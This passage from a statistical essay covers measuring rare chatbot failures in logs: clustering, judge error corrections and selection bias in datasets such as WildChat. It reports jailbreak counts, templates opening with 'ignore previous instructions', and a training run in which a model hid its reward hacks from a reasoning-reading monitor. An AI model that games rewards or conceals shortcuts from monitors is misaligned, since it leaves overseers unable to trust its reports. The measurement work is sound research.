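The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is called the design effect. *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* (Deng, Knoblich and Lu, 2018) describes its two extremes. When ρ = 0, the factor is 1 and the records carry as much information as independent ones. When ρ = 1, the factor is m and all of a user's records together carry only as much information as one record.

Even a weak correlation within clusters can greatly increase the standard error when clusters are large. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* reports that a correlation of 0.01 multiplies the standard error by 1.04 with 10 records per cluster, 1.41 with 100, and 3.31 with 1,000.

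Unequal clusters make the problem worse, because most records then come from clusters much larger than the average one. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the design effect for this case, where n̄ is the average cluster size and CV is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their average:

1 + ((CV² + 1) × n̄ − 1) × ρ

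With an average of 10 records per user and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1.45 if all users are equally active, but it rises to 5.95 if the CV of records per user is 3. Rutterford and colleagues recommend allowing for unequal cluster sizes (here, records per user) once the CV exceeds 0.23, and chatbot logs probably exceed that by a wide margin. Hicke and Tomlinson found a long tail in the number of days people used Copilot, with a few very active users and many occasional ones.

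### One jailbreak prompt from 211 users

An analyst rarely knows ρ in advance, but for rare events, the number of users who produced the cases limits the precision of the count. If U independent users produced all the cases, the standard error is at least the count divided by √U, however many cases there are.

WildChat is a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to share their transcripts in return for free access. One jailbreak prompt appears in it 3,903 times, from 211 users. If every use were independent, the relative standard error of that count would be 1/√3,903, or 1.6%. If the users are the independent units, it is at least 1/√211, or 6.9%. Treating users rather than uses as independent therefore raises the 95% margin of error from about 3% to at least 13%.

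The 6.9% applies only if all 211 people used the prompt equally often, about 18 or 19 times each. If one of them had sent it 1,000 times and the others had shared the rest evenly, the relative standard error would be 26%. Even that could be too low if most of the 211 copied the prompt from the same web page, because the page's popularity would have affected all of them at once.

WildChat contains exactly 3,903 uses. The standard error describes how much that count would vary if researchers collected another million conversations in the same way from other people.

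### Concentration in WildChat-4.8M

In WildChat-4.8M, a later and larger release, conversations are even more concentrated among a few network addresses. The release identifies users only by a scrambled version of these addresses. Before studying it, Hicke and Tomlinson removed every address that had more than 161 conversations or that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages. This removed 3,099 addresses (fewer than 0.2% of the total) and 677,000 conversations (21% of the total), leaving 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 addresses.

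The average of 1.7 conversations per address understates the effect of clustering, because conversations are spread unevenly across addresses. The removed addresses averaged about 218 conversations each. If we average over conversations instead of addresses, the mean cluster size is at least 47. With ρ = 0.1, the formula for equal clusters gives a design effect of 1.07, while the formula for unequal clusters gives at least 5.6.

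Shared networks explain part of this concentration. Everyone at a university or company may appear under one address, and Hicke and Tomlinson designed their filter to remove such cases. Requests from strangers who share an address have less in common than repeated requests from one person, so ρ is probably lower for them. Conversely, one person who changes device or network appears as several users.

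Scripts are a bigger problem. Hicke and Tomlinson call a conversation "templated" if at least 100 conversations begin with the same 500 characters. They found 774 templates, which account for 39% of WildChat-4.8M. The most common, a set of instructions for a chatbot in a gaming group, appears 200,698 times. Nine of the ten largest templates arrived mostly in intense bursts after September 2024, and they left everything from that month onward out of their main analysis. Removing only the templated conversations cut the spikes by more than half but still left an abnormal number of conversations and users.

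If we treat each template as a cluster, the ten largest alone are enough to put the average conversation in a cluster of more than 20,000. If ρ were only 0.01, the design effect would be about 209, and 3.2 million conversations would give the same precision as about 15,000 independent ones. The real correlation could be higher or lower, since a script for translating recipes may fail on every recipe or only on a few.

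An analyst who grouped records by network address would count much of the scripted traffic as new, independent people, because the number of different addresses also spiked during the bursts and the share of conversations from previously active addresses fell.

Templates can also distort a count of jailbreaks. Three of the ten largest begin with a command to ignore previous instructions, a common opening for jailbreaks, followed by a harmless request, such as one for a text about a film or a summary of a job advertisement. A search for that opening would count at least 72,800 conversations from these three templates as jailbreak attempts, or 2.3% of all conversations.

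### Standard errors from whole users

The simplest correction leaves the failure rate unchanged and recalculates its standard error from users instead of records. For each user, the analyst takes the number of failures f and subtracts the number expected at the overall rate r, which is r times the user's number of records n. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, divided by the total number of records N:

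SE = √(Σ(f − rn)²) ÷ N

If 1,000 users have 10 records each and there are 100 failures in total, the failure rate is 1%. If 100 different users have one failure each, the standard error is 0.09 percentage points, close to the 0.10 given by the formula for independent records. If ten users have ten failures each, the standard error rises to 0.31 points, because the rate then depends on only ten people.

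Technology companies use this calculation in online experiments, where one user can contribute many sessions. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) warns that treating those sessions as independent underestimates the variance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for AI tests that ask several questions about the same text. On one reading test, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Miller also advises publishing the number of clusters beside the number of questions. For a log, the equivalent would be the number of users, preferably with the number who had at least one failure.

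The method needs many clusters. *GYROval* (2026), which presents a test of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 as the usual minimum. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to give false alarms 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. For a rare failure, it makes sense to count only users with at least one failure toward this minimum, because the others add almost nothing to the sum. For data with too few clusters, Bowyer and colleagues suggest a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own failure rate that varies around the overall rate.

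Chiang, Sasaki and Wang (2023), in *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data*, show that a few very large clusters can also make the usual clustered standard errors unreliable, however large the sample and even if there are thousands of small clusters. They found that 77% of empirical articles in two leading economics journals in 2020 and 2021 failed the condition that the method requires. One of their remedies reweights clusters by size and remains valid even under Zipf's law, where the second-largest cluster is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third of its size, and so on. But reweighting changes the estimator, so the analyst has to report that change as well.

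### Resampling users or weeks

The bootstrap reaches a similar result without a formula. The analyst draws users at random from the log, with replacement, until the new sample has as many users as the original. Each draw includes all of that user's records, and a user drawn twice counts twice. The analyst recalculates the failure rate and repeats this several thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this for AI tests.

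Resampling is useful for quantities that have no simple formula, such as the position of a jailbreak type in a ranking. It fails when the sample contains no failures, because every resample then gives a rate of zero. The rule of three still works if the analyst applies it to users. If none of 10,000 randomly chosen users had a failure, the upper limit is 3 in 10,000 users.

A record can belong to both a user and a template, so resampling only users may not be enough. Bakshy and Eckles (2013), in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, studied a similar problem at Facebook, where two records could share a user, an advertisement or both. They used real data to create artificial experiments with no average effect, then counted how often each method reported one. Resampling both users and advertisements was sometimes necessary to get close to the intended rate of false alarms.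 In a chatbot log, this means giving every user and every template a random weight, then weighting each record by the product of the two.

Resampling whole weeks addresses a different uncertainty, which is how much the rate might have differed in another period. It captures news events and system changes that affect all users together. But a model may not stay in service for enough weeks. The four sampling periods in the study by Williams and colleagues lasted between two and 14 weeks, far short of 50. Neighbouring weeks are also likely to be similar, so even 14 weeks provide less information than 14 independent weeks would.

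### Capping users and removing duplicates

An analyst can also keep at most a fixed number of randomly chosen records from each user, so that no single user dominates the sample. With a cap of five records per user, the design effect from users cannot exceed 1 + 4ρ.

A cap also changes what the rate measures. Suppose 990 people send 10 messages each, with a failure rate of 0.1%, and 10 people send 1,000 messages each, with a failure rate of 1%. The failure rate per message is 0.55%. Keeping one message from each person gives an expected rate of 0.11%, which is the average of the users' individual rates. Deng and colleagues also distinguish an average over users from an average over all observations. The analyst can recover the rate per message by weighting each retained record by the number of messages it represents, but the large weights bring back much of the variance that the cap removed.

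Removing near-duplicates changes the quantity being estimated even more. If the analyst keeps one copy of each prompt, the jailbreak with 3,903 uses counts once, the same as a prompt that one person tried once. The result estimates the share of distinct prompts that lead to a failure. This is useful for building a varied test set, but it doesn't measure how often users encounter failures. Copies of a prompt can also receive different replies, so averaging the failure rate across a prompt's copies is better than keeping one copy at random.

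The estimated rates also depend on how duplicates are defined. The 500-character rule misses a template with a changed first word, and it merges thousands of translation requests that contain different texts. An analyst should therefore publish the rule along with the rates before and after applying it.

| Method | What the rate measures | What the interval allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Standard errors clustered by user | Share of all records that fail | Different users |
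| Resampling whole users | Share of all records that fail | Different users |
| Resampling whole weeks | Share of all records that fail | Different periods |
| One record per user, unweighted | Failure rate of the average user | Different users |
| One entry per distinct prompt | Failure rate of the average distinct prompt | Different prompts |

### OpenAI's error bars

Williams and colleagues computed their published error bars as if every turn were independent. Whether the bars are too narrow depends on which population the rates describe. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that correlation within groups is not enough to justify clustering standard errors. When estimating a population average, the analyst should ask whether the population includes clusters that were left out because only some clusters were sampled.

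Clustering standard errors when it isn't needed can make them much too large. Abadie and colleagues simulated a population of 10 million units in 100 groups and drew 1% of the units at random. The ordinary standard error for a treatment effect was correct, and the clustered one was 25 times as large.

OpenAI's researchers also sampled turns at random from a very large pool. At the mid-2025 rate, ChatGPT users would send about 36 billion messages in two weeks, so a sample of 700,000 would include roughly one in 52,000. Someone who sent 1,000 messages would contribute 0.02 records on average. Even if everyone were that active and ρ were 1, the design effect would be only about 1.02. If the exclusions left only a tenth of the traffic, it would be about 1.2. The error bars for the GPT-5.4 rates are therefore about right for describing eligible traffic in those two weeks.

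The design effect depends on how messages are sampled. OpenAI's figures on users in distress imply three or four flagged messages for each user with signs of psychosis or mania. If researchers had drawn users at random and read all their messages, the design effect for the rate of flagged messages would have been at least 3.7.

The error bars are much less suitable for predicting the rate in a later period. Williams and colleagues found that rates could vary considerably from week to week under the same model, and the sample covers only two weeks, however many turns it contains.

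Three models also each wrote new replies to 100,000 randomly selected WildChat conversations, to test whether public data could stand in for ChatGPT traffic. Clustering matters more here because the sample is used to estimate rates in a different population. If the jailbreak prompt with 3,903 uses were as common in that sample as in the million-conversation release, it would appear about 390 times. A model that failed on a tenth of those would have 39 failures per 100,000 conversations from that prompt alone. That is higher than GPT-5.4's total rate in deployment for 13 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

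The study's formal tests depend less on turns being independent. They compare forecasting errors across categories of misbehaviour, so adding more turns from the same user does not create more evidence. But they treat the categories as independent, and a surge in requests that need tools could raise the rates of "lying about tools" and "misrepresenting work completion" together.

### Logs without user identifiers

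All the corrections that group records by user require knowing which records came from the same user. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) lists knowing the clusters among the method's basic assumptions, along with independence between clusters. Privacy rules often make it impossible to link records to users. Williams and colleagues, for example, worked with conversations from which an automatic process had already removed account identifiers.

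A company can solve most of the problem before it deletes them. Expanding the square in the formula for the clustered standard error gives:

Σ(f − rn)² = Σf² − 2rΣfn + r²Σn²

An automated system can calculate the three sums on the right and give analysts only those totals, so they never need to see which user sent what. The company could also replace each account name with a random code that expires when the study ends, or draw one record per user and keep only its weight.

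If the identifiers are already gone and the failure is rare, the analyst can compare the flagged records with one another, which is a small job for 96 records. Matching prompts, shared unusual phrases or closely spaced times suggest a common source. If the 96 records fall into 30 such groups, and each group comes from one source, the relative standard error is at least 1/√30, or 18%, instead of 10%. This check can miss a person who produces the same failure with very different requests.

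The analyst can also show the interval under several assumed design effects. For the rate of 13.7 violent replies per 100,000, the 95% interval is about 11 to 16 if the records are independent. It widens to about 8 to 19 with a design effect of 4, and to about 5 to 22 with a design effect of 10. Readers can then judge whether a conclusion depends on the assumed design effect, which nobody can check.

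## How do the judge's mistakes distort a low rate?

The calculations so far treat every flagged record as a failure and every unflagged record as harmless, but real judges raise false alarms and miss failures. When failures are rare, false alarms usually distort the estimated rate more, because almost every record is harmless and could be wrongly flagged, while very few are failures that could be missed.

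### From the true rate to the observed rate

A judge's sensitivity, Se, is the share of failures that it flags. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of non-failures that it leaves unflagged, so its false-alarm rate is 1 − Sp. If a share θ of all records are failures, the judge correctly flags Se × θ of the records and wrongly flags (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ). The observed rate q is the sum of the two:

q = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

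In a hypothetical log of 1,000,000 conversations, the true failure rate is 0.05%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Other conversations | 1,000 | 998,500 | 999,500 |
| Total | 1,450 | 998,550 | 1,000,000 |

The observed rate is 0.145%, almost three times the true rate, and only 31% of the flags are correct.

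False alarms also hide improvement. If the developer halved the true failure rate to 0.025%, the observed rate would fall from 0.145% to 0.122%, a drop of only 16%.

The same judge would understate a common failure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true rate at which false positives and false negatives cancel, (1 − Sp)/((1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)). For this judge, that rate is about 1%. The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when it is above.

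OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its figures on users in distress that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. Similarly, an accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. At that prevalence, a judge with 90% sensitivity needs a specificity above 99.99% for most of its flags to be correct.

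If a judge flags failures more often than non-failures, its false-alarm rate is at most the observed rate q, so its specificity is at least 1 − q. OpenAI's judge flagged 13.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies for violence, so its specificity on that traffic was at least 99.986%. Even so, every one of those flags could be false. Or half could be false while the judge missed half the real cases, which would make the published rate exactly right.

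### What 95% agreement leaves open

A common way to validate a judge is to report how often it agrees with human labels. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 conversations, a judge that never flags anything agrees with a perfect human labeller 99.9% of the time.

Suppose instead that a judge agrees with people on 95% of randomly drawn conversations, so it disagrees on 50 out of every 1,000. At most one of those 50 can be a missed failure, so at least 49 are false alarms. The observed rate is therefore between 4.9% and 5.1%, about 50 times the true rate. The agreement figure also doesn't show whether the judge catches real failures.

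A validation set with more failures gives more information about sensitivity, but the agreement rate alone is still ambiguous. If half the records are failures, agreement is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Agreement of 95% could then mean 90% sensitivity and 100% specificity, which would turn a true rate of 0.1% into an observed rate of 0.09%. It could also mean 100% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which would turn the same true rate into 10.1%.

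*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of this kind in its own judge, a classifier called WildGuard. The researchers sent jailbreak prompts and other requests to small language models and used WildGuard to label each reply as a refusal or not. Two of them then labelled 1,200 replies by hand. WildGuard's labels matched theirs for an estimated 88.0% of replies. But on the two collections of jailbreak prompts that mattered most to the study, people agreed with only about 60% of WildGuard's compliance labels. Most of the errors were refusals that WildGuard had labelled as compliance.

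### Subtracting the false alarms

If the sensitivity and specificity are known, we can solve the formula for the true rate:

θ = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the observed rate, then divides to account for missed failures. In the example, (0.145% − 0.1%) ÷ 0.899 gives the true rate of 0.05%.

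In practice, the analyst has to estimate the specificity from hand-labelled records. Suppose the analyst counts how many conversations the judge flags out of 1,000 randomly chosen ones that people have confirmed contain no failure. The expected count is one. Assume for simplicity that the sensitivity is known to be 90%.

| False alarms among the 1,000 | Chance | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
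| 0 | 37% | 0.161% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.050% |
| 2 | 18% | −0.061% |
| 3 or more | 8% | −0.17% or lower |

The estimate is negative in about a quarter of such studies and more than three times the true rate in over a third of them. It is negative when the judge's false-alarm rate in the hand-labelled set is higher than the rate at which it flags anything in the log. This can happen by chance or because the hand-labelled set contains harder cases than the log. A negative result shows that the specificity estimate is too poor to use. Replacing the negative number with zero hides this problem and makes the result look like good news.

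The standard error of the corrected rate shows where the uncertainty comes from. If n is the number of records with only a judge label, m₀ the number of hand-labelled non-failures and m₁ the number of hand-labelled failures, the variance given by Lee and colleagues is approximately:

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

When a failure is rare, most of the absolute error in its estimated rate comes from error in the judge's estimated specificity. The variance formula weights the specificity's variance by (1 − θ)², which is close to 1 when the true rate θ is low, and the sensitivity's variance by θ², which is tiny. With hand labels for 10,000 conversations chosen at random from the log of a million, the standard error is 36 per 100,000, and about 94% of the variance comes from the specificity. The 95% interval around a true rate of 50 per 100,000 runs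 from −21 to 121. Running the judge on another ten million conversations would barely narrow it.

Estimating the failure rate directly from the same 10,000 labels, without a judge, would give a standard error of 22 per 100,000, so the judge has made the estimate worse. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a corrected judge beats hand labels alone. With 90% sensitivity and a rare failure, the judge's false-alarm rate must be below about 72% of the failure rate, which here means a specificity above 99.964%. Even at a failure rate of 50%, where the condition is easiest to meet, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must get at least 85% of labels right. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven recent judges met the condition when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier test.

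Youden's J, defined as Se + Sp − 1, is a common summary of a judge's quality and is also the denominator of the correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking J before trusting any corrected estimate, because a small denominator magnifies every error. For a rare failure, a large J is necessary but not enough. The judge in the example has a J of 0.899, and the correction is still useless with 10,000 labels.

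Some refinements designed for common failures can also cause errors when failures are rare. To make their interval more reliable with small samples, Lee and colleagues add one correct label and one false alarm to the hand-labelled non-failures. If the judge made no mistakes on 1,000 non-failures, the adjusted false-alarm rate is still about 100 per 100,000, more than seven times OpenAI's observed rate for violence.

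*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to a 75% interval calculated from hand labels. This adds some bias to reduce variance, and the method's mean squared error was up to 9% lower than that of comparable methods. But if the judge raised no false alarms in 1,000 hand-labeled records, an equal-tailed 75% interval for its false-alarm rate would start at about 13 per 100,000. The method would then have to attribute nearly all of a rate like 13.7 per 100,000 to false alarms, even though the labeled records contained none.

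Pinterest leaves the correction out of its published metric. Dobi and colleagues call the correction optional and prefer to keep the metric simple and monitor the judge's error rates over time. That is reasonable for detecting changes if the error rates stay constant, but the published level still includes the judge's false alarms.

### Checking flagged and unflagged records by hand

Measuring specificity on random non-failures is inefficient because so few of them are false alarms. All the false alarms in a log are among the flagged records, so in the example, hand-labelling the 1,450 flagged conversations would show exactly how many false alarms the judge raised in a million conversations.

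This suggests a two-phase sample. The judge labels the whole log, and people then label one random sample of flagged records and another of unflagged records. The estimate is:

(share flagged × share of checked flags that are failures) + (share unflagged × share of checked unflagged records that are failures)

This method uses the weighted sample described earlier, with the judge as the cheap classifier and people providing the final labels. It needs no separate estimate of sensitivity or specificity, and the resulting rate can't be negative. If people checked 300 of the 1,450 flags, they would estimate the confirmed part of the failure rate at about 45 per 100,000, give or take 8.

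*Prediction-powered inference* is a related method for hand labels drawn uniformly from the log. It starts from the judge's rate and subtracts the judge's average error on the hand-labelled records:

estimated rate = q − average of (judge's label − hand label)

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimator has a smaller large-sample variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. A tuned version multiplies the judge's labels by a number λ chosen to minimise the variance. For the judge in the example, the best λ is about 0.31, so each flag counts as roughly a third of a failure, which is close to the share of flags that are correct.

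The table applies the large-sample formulas to the example, with a true rate of 50 per 100,000 and 10,000 hand labels in every case.

| How people and judge are combined | Standard error, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction, random hand labels | 36 |
| Prediction-powered inference, random hand labels | 33 |
| Random hand labels alone | 22 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, random hand labels | 19 |
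| Two-phase: all 1,450 flagged, 8,550 unflagged | 8 |

Chen and colleagues also show that, for yes-or-no labels, the tuned version reaches the lowest variance possible when the hand labels are a random subset, so no better formula could reduce the 19 much further. The improvement to 8 comes from choosing which records people label.

The two-phase sample is weak at measuring the failures that the judge missed. There are 50 among the 998,550 unflagged conversations, so a sample of 8,550 contains fewer than one on average, and about 65% of such samples contain none. When a sample contains none, the estimate is 45 per 100,000, and a standard error calculated from the data includes no uncertainty about missed failures. By the rule of three, however, the unflagged conversations could contain up to 35 further failures per 100,000. A published rate could state both figures, with 45 per 100,000 confirmed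 and at most about 35 more that the judge missed.

If the judge gives a score instead of a yes or no, people can review a larger share of the unflagged records that it nearly flagged. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* also divides records by the judge's confidence, but applies its own estimation method to each group. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, and the gains were largest when hand labels were scarce.

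The analyst has to weight the hand labels by how they were selected, whatever the design. Chang and colleagues deliberately took 40% of their first sample from replies on which WildGuard and another judge disagreed. Without weighting, WildGuard's accuracy in that sample was 75.8%. Weighting each reply to reflect how common its type was raised this to the 88.0% reported above.

Prediction-powered inference is especially error-prone when the hand-labelled records are unrepresentative. Suppose half of them are failures because the team collected examples to test the judge. The judge misses 10% of failures, so the failure rate it gives for those records is almost 5 percentage points below the human-labelled rate. The method adds this difference to the observed 0.145% and returns a failure rate of 5.1%, about 100 times too high.

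The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 0.05%. Lee and colleagues favour it for that reason, since it requires only that the judge's error rates on failures and on non-failures are the same in the test set and the log, even if the proportion of failures differs. But test sets tend to contain harder non-failures than ordinary traffic does, so a specificity measured on a test set may not apply to the log. A company can avoid this problem by hand-labelling records from its own log.

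### Correction factors do not travel

Chang and colleagues used a simpler correction, multiplying the judge's rate by the share of its flags that people confirmed and ignoring the failures it missed. In a second audit, of jailbreak prompts sent to 150 models, the share of replies that complied was 54.9% according to the judge and 29.7% according to people. The judge's missed cases made up only 0.7% of all replies, so ignoring them had little effect on the estimate.

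| Source of jailbreak prompts | Factor in first audit | Factor in second audit |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| HarmBench | 0.60 | 0.48 |

The correction reduced the average compliance rate across the 150 models from 52.8% to 27.8%, with an interval of 23.0% to 32.4% that accounts for errors in the audit. Using the first audit's factor would have made the corrected rates on HarmBench prompts about 24% higher.

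A factor like this depends on how common the failure is, even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The second audit implies a sensitivity of about 98% and a specificity of about 63%. If only 5% of the replies had complied instead of 30%, the right factor would have been 0.12. Applying "about 0.6" to a log in which jailbreaks rarely succeed will therefore overstate the rate several times over.

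### When judges and people disagree

*WILDCHAT* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of judge can matter even when the content is common. The paper used two automatic classifiers, Detoxify and OpenAI's Moderation tool, to look for toxic messages.

| Share flagged as toxic | Detoxify | Moderation | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 8.12% | 6.05% | 10.46% | 3.73% |
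| Chatbot turns | 3.91% | 5.18% | 6.58% | 2.50% |

The reported toxicity rate for user turns could be 3.73% if both classifiers, Detoxify and Moderation, had to flag a turn, or 10.46% if only one did. Sampling error is negligible compared with this gap because there were more than 2.5 million turns. Detoxify flagged more of the users' messages and Moderation flagged more of the chatbot's, so neither classifier was consistently stricter.

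Zhao and colleagues checked some of the turns that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic, so the main error was missed cases, the opposite of what Chang and colleagues found. The overlap between the two classifiers gives a rough idea of how many toxic turns both missed. Detoxify flagged 62% of the turns that Moderation flagged. If it caught the same share of all toxic turns and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 8.12% ÷ 0.62, or about 13%. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from how many animals they catch twice. The calculation assumes that the classifiers miss cases independently. Both probably miss the same subtle messages, which would make the true rate higher than 13%, while false alarms would make it lower.

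Requiring two judges to agree can remove many false alarms for a rare failure, but not the mistakes both judges make. People confirmed the label 91% to 95% of the time when WildGuard and the second judge agreed, but WildGuard was right only about 40% of the time when they disagreed. Agreement between judges is therefore a poor substitute for human checks, but it is useful for deciding which records people should check first.

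Human labels contain errors too. If every reply had a right answer and OpenAI's clinicians each made independent mistakes at the same rate, their 71% to 77% agreement would mean each was wrong 13% to 18% of the time. A perfect judge compared with any one of them would then appear to be wrong just as often. The clinicians were rating difficult conversations, and they would probably disagree far less on ordinary ones. But a low rate depends on how borderline cases are labelled, so a few doubtful labels can change it substantially.

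Averaging several people's labels helps only if their mistakes differ. In the second audit by Chang and colleagues, the two labellers disagreed 28 times about whether a reply was a refusal or a harmless form of compliance, and in 27 of those cases the same person chose refusal. They understood the definition differently, so more labels from the same two people would not resolve the disagreement. They settled their disagreements by discussion before comparing any labels with the judge's. A report could also give the rate under each person's labels, so that readers can see how much it depends on the definition.

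### When a judge's sensitivity changes

A judge's sensitivity depends partly on the failures it is judging. If it catches every obvious failure and half of the subtle ones, its sensitivity drops when a larger share of a new model's failures are subtle, even if the judge is unchanged.

Fiedler measured a similar effect with biology exam questions. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on another's. On mathematics questions, the two values were almost equal, at 0.67 and 0.64. Hand labels collected for one model may therefore be useless for correcting another model's rate.

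The risk is greatest for judges that rely on the model's written reasoning. Training can change what a model writes about its behaviour without making the behaviour less common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. These shortcuts, or reward hacks, let a model earn a good score without doing the task properly. The model's open discussion of them fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

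Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common over the same run. It also reports that in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This supports the view that pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, made the model stop mentioning them. The run was small and was not part of any production model.

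A judge that recognises a shortcut only if the reasoning mentions it would have had a sensitivity of at most 88.8% at the start of the run and at most 63.6% at the end. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. At those maximum sensitivities, the judge would have caught 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126, and so reported a 10% fall. A count of words related to shortcuts would have been even more misleading, since it fell by 61%.

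Training a model can also raise the judge's sensitivity to its failures. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, trained a model to acknowledge when a hint in the question had influenced its answer, then rewarded it for following hints that pointed to wrong answers. The model acknowledged the influence 94% of the time, compared with 10% for a model that had not been trained to acknowledge hints. Undetected shortcuts made up 6% of the first model's replies and 88% of the other's. A judge that reads the reasoning would have caught a much larger share of the first model's shortcuts, so comparing the two flagged rates would have made the more open model look worse.

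OpenAI's rate of "fabricated facts" would fall if a later model wrote less about its doubts, even if it made just as many false statements. The rate at which a model states that it is being evaluated has the same weakness.

Hand-labelling unflagged records can reveal the change if people can recognise the failure from the model's reply or actions. They could run the model's code, or compare its account of its work with a log of the tools it used. If they rely on the model's reasoning, as the judge does, they will miss the same failures, and the corrected rate will be wrong in the same direction. Analysts should therefore repeat the hand checks for each new model and include evidence that the judge did not see.

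## Who is in the log and who is missing?

Even a perfect judge can label only the records it receives, and every log leaves out some users and conversations. How much this distorts the measured rate depends on how records are selected for the log.

Let a₁ be the chance that a failure enters the log and a₀ the chance that any other record does. If θ is the failure rate in all use, the rate in the log is:

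θa₁ ÷ (θa₁ + (1 − θ)a₀)

For a rare failure, the measured rate is usually close to θ × a₁/a₀. The measured rate is right if failures and other records are equally likely to enter the log, even if the log holds only a tiny part of all traffic. If failures are ten times as likely as other records to enter, the measured rate is about ten times too high. In the weighted samples described earlier, the analyst chose these chances and could correct for them. In most logs, the chances depend on what users, companies and websites do, and are unknown.

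| Source | How a record gets in | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own traffic | Automatically, unless a setting, a contract or a technical limit keeps it out | Whole products and groups of customers are missing |
| Chats volunteered for release | The user accepts publication in return for free access, or shares a chat | The offer attracts particular people and uses |
| Chats with user feedback | The user rates a reply | People rate replies that please or annoy them |
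| Publicly reported incidents | Someone notices a failure and publishes it | Interactions without a failure never enter |

Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 replies, of which 100 are failures, and users rate 5% of the failures and 0.5% of the other replies. The rated replies then include 5 failures and about 500 others, so their failure rate is about 1%, or about ten times the true rate of 0.1%.

User feedback can make failures look rarer than they are. Users who believe a made-up fact don't complain about it, and users whose jailbreaks work have little reason to report them. Rating habits can also change over time, so complaints can rise or fall even when the failure rate stays the same.

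### One classifier, six collections

Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's Moderation classifier on WildChat and five other collections. Three of the six hold real conversations between users and chatbots: WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M (from a website where visitors try out and compare models), and ShareGPT (ChatGPT conversations that people chose to share).

| Collection | Who wrote the prompts | User turns flagged | Chatbot turns flagged |
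|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Visitors to a free chatbot | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors trying out models | 3.08% | 4.12% |
| Open Assistant | Crowdsourced contributors | 0.53% | 0.45% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users who shared a chat | 0.16% | 0.28% |
| Alpaca | A language model | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Dolly | Experts | 0.00% | 0.04% |

The tool flagged about one user turn in 17 in WildChat and one in 600 in ShareGPT, a 38-fold difference. People probably share conversations they are happy for others to read, while WildChat's users could expect anonymity.

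Sampling error can't explain much of this difference. The LMSYS figure is the least certain because it comes from a random sample of only 1,000 records. If those records match the collection's average of two turns per conversation, the sample would hold about 2,000 user turns, about 62 of them flagged. The 95% interval is then about 2.3% to 3.8% if the turns are independent. A design effect of 4 would widen it to about 1.6% to 4.6%, still below WildChat's 6.05%.

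The gap also varies by type of content. The tool flagged sexual content 74 times as often in WildChat as in ShareGPT, but violence only 13 times and harassment 12 times as often, so no single multiplier could convert one collection's rates into the other's.

Some of the difference may come from the classifier, because a classifier can be more accurate in one language than in another. English accounts for 92% of turns in ShareGPT, 78% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 53% in WildChat.

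### How WildChat found its users

WildChat's conversations came from two chatbots, one running GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4, on Hugging Face Spaces, part of a website where developers publish models and demonstrations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, anyone could use them for free and without an account after agreeing twice to the collection and publication of their data. People posted the link on several Reddit forums.

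Zhao and colleagues warn that most users probably work in or around information technology, because of where they hosted the service. They add that the Reddit links may have brought in too many people from those forums, and that anonymity may have attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a site that requires registration. Anonymity could therefore account for part of the high toxicity rate.

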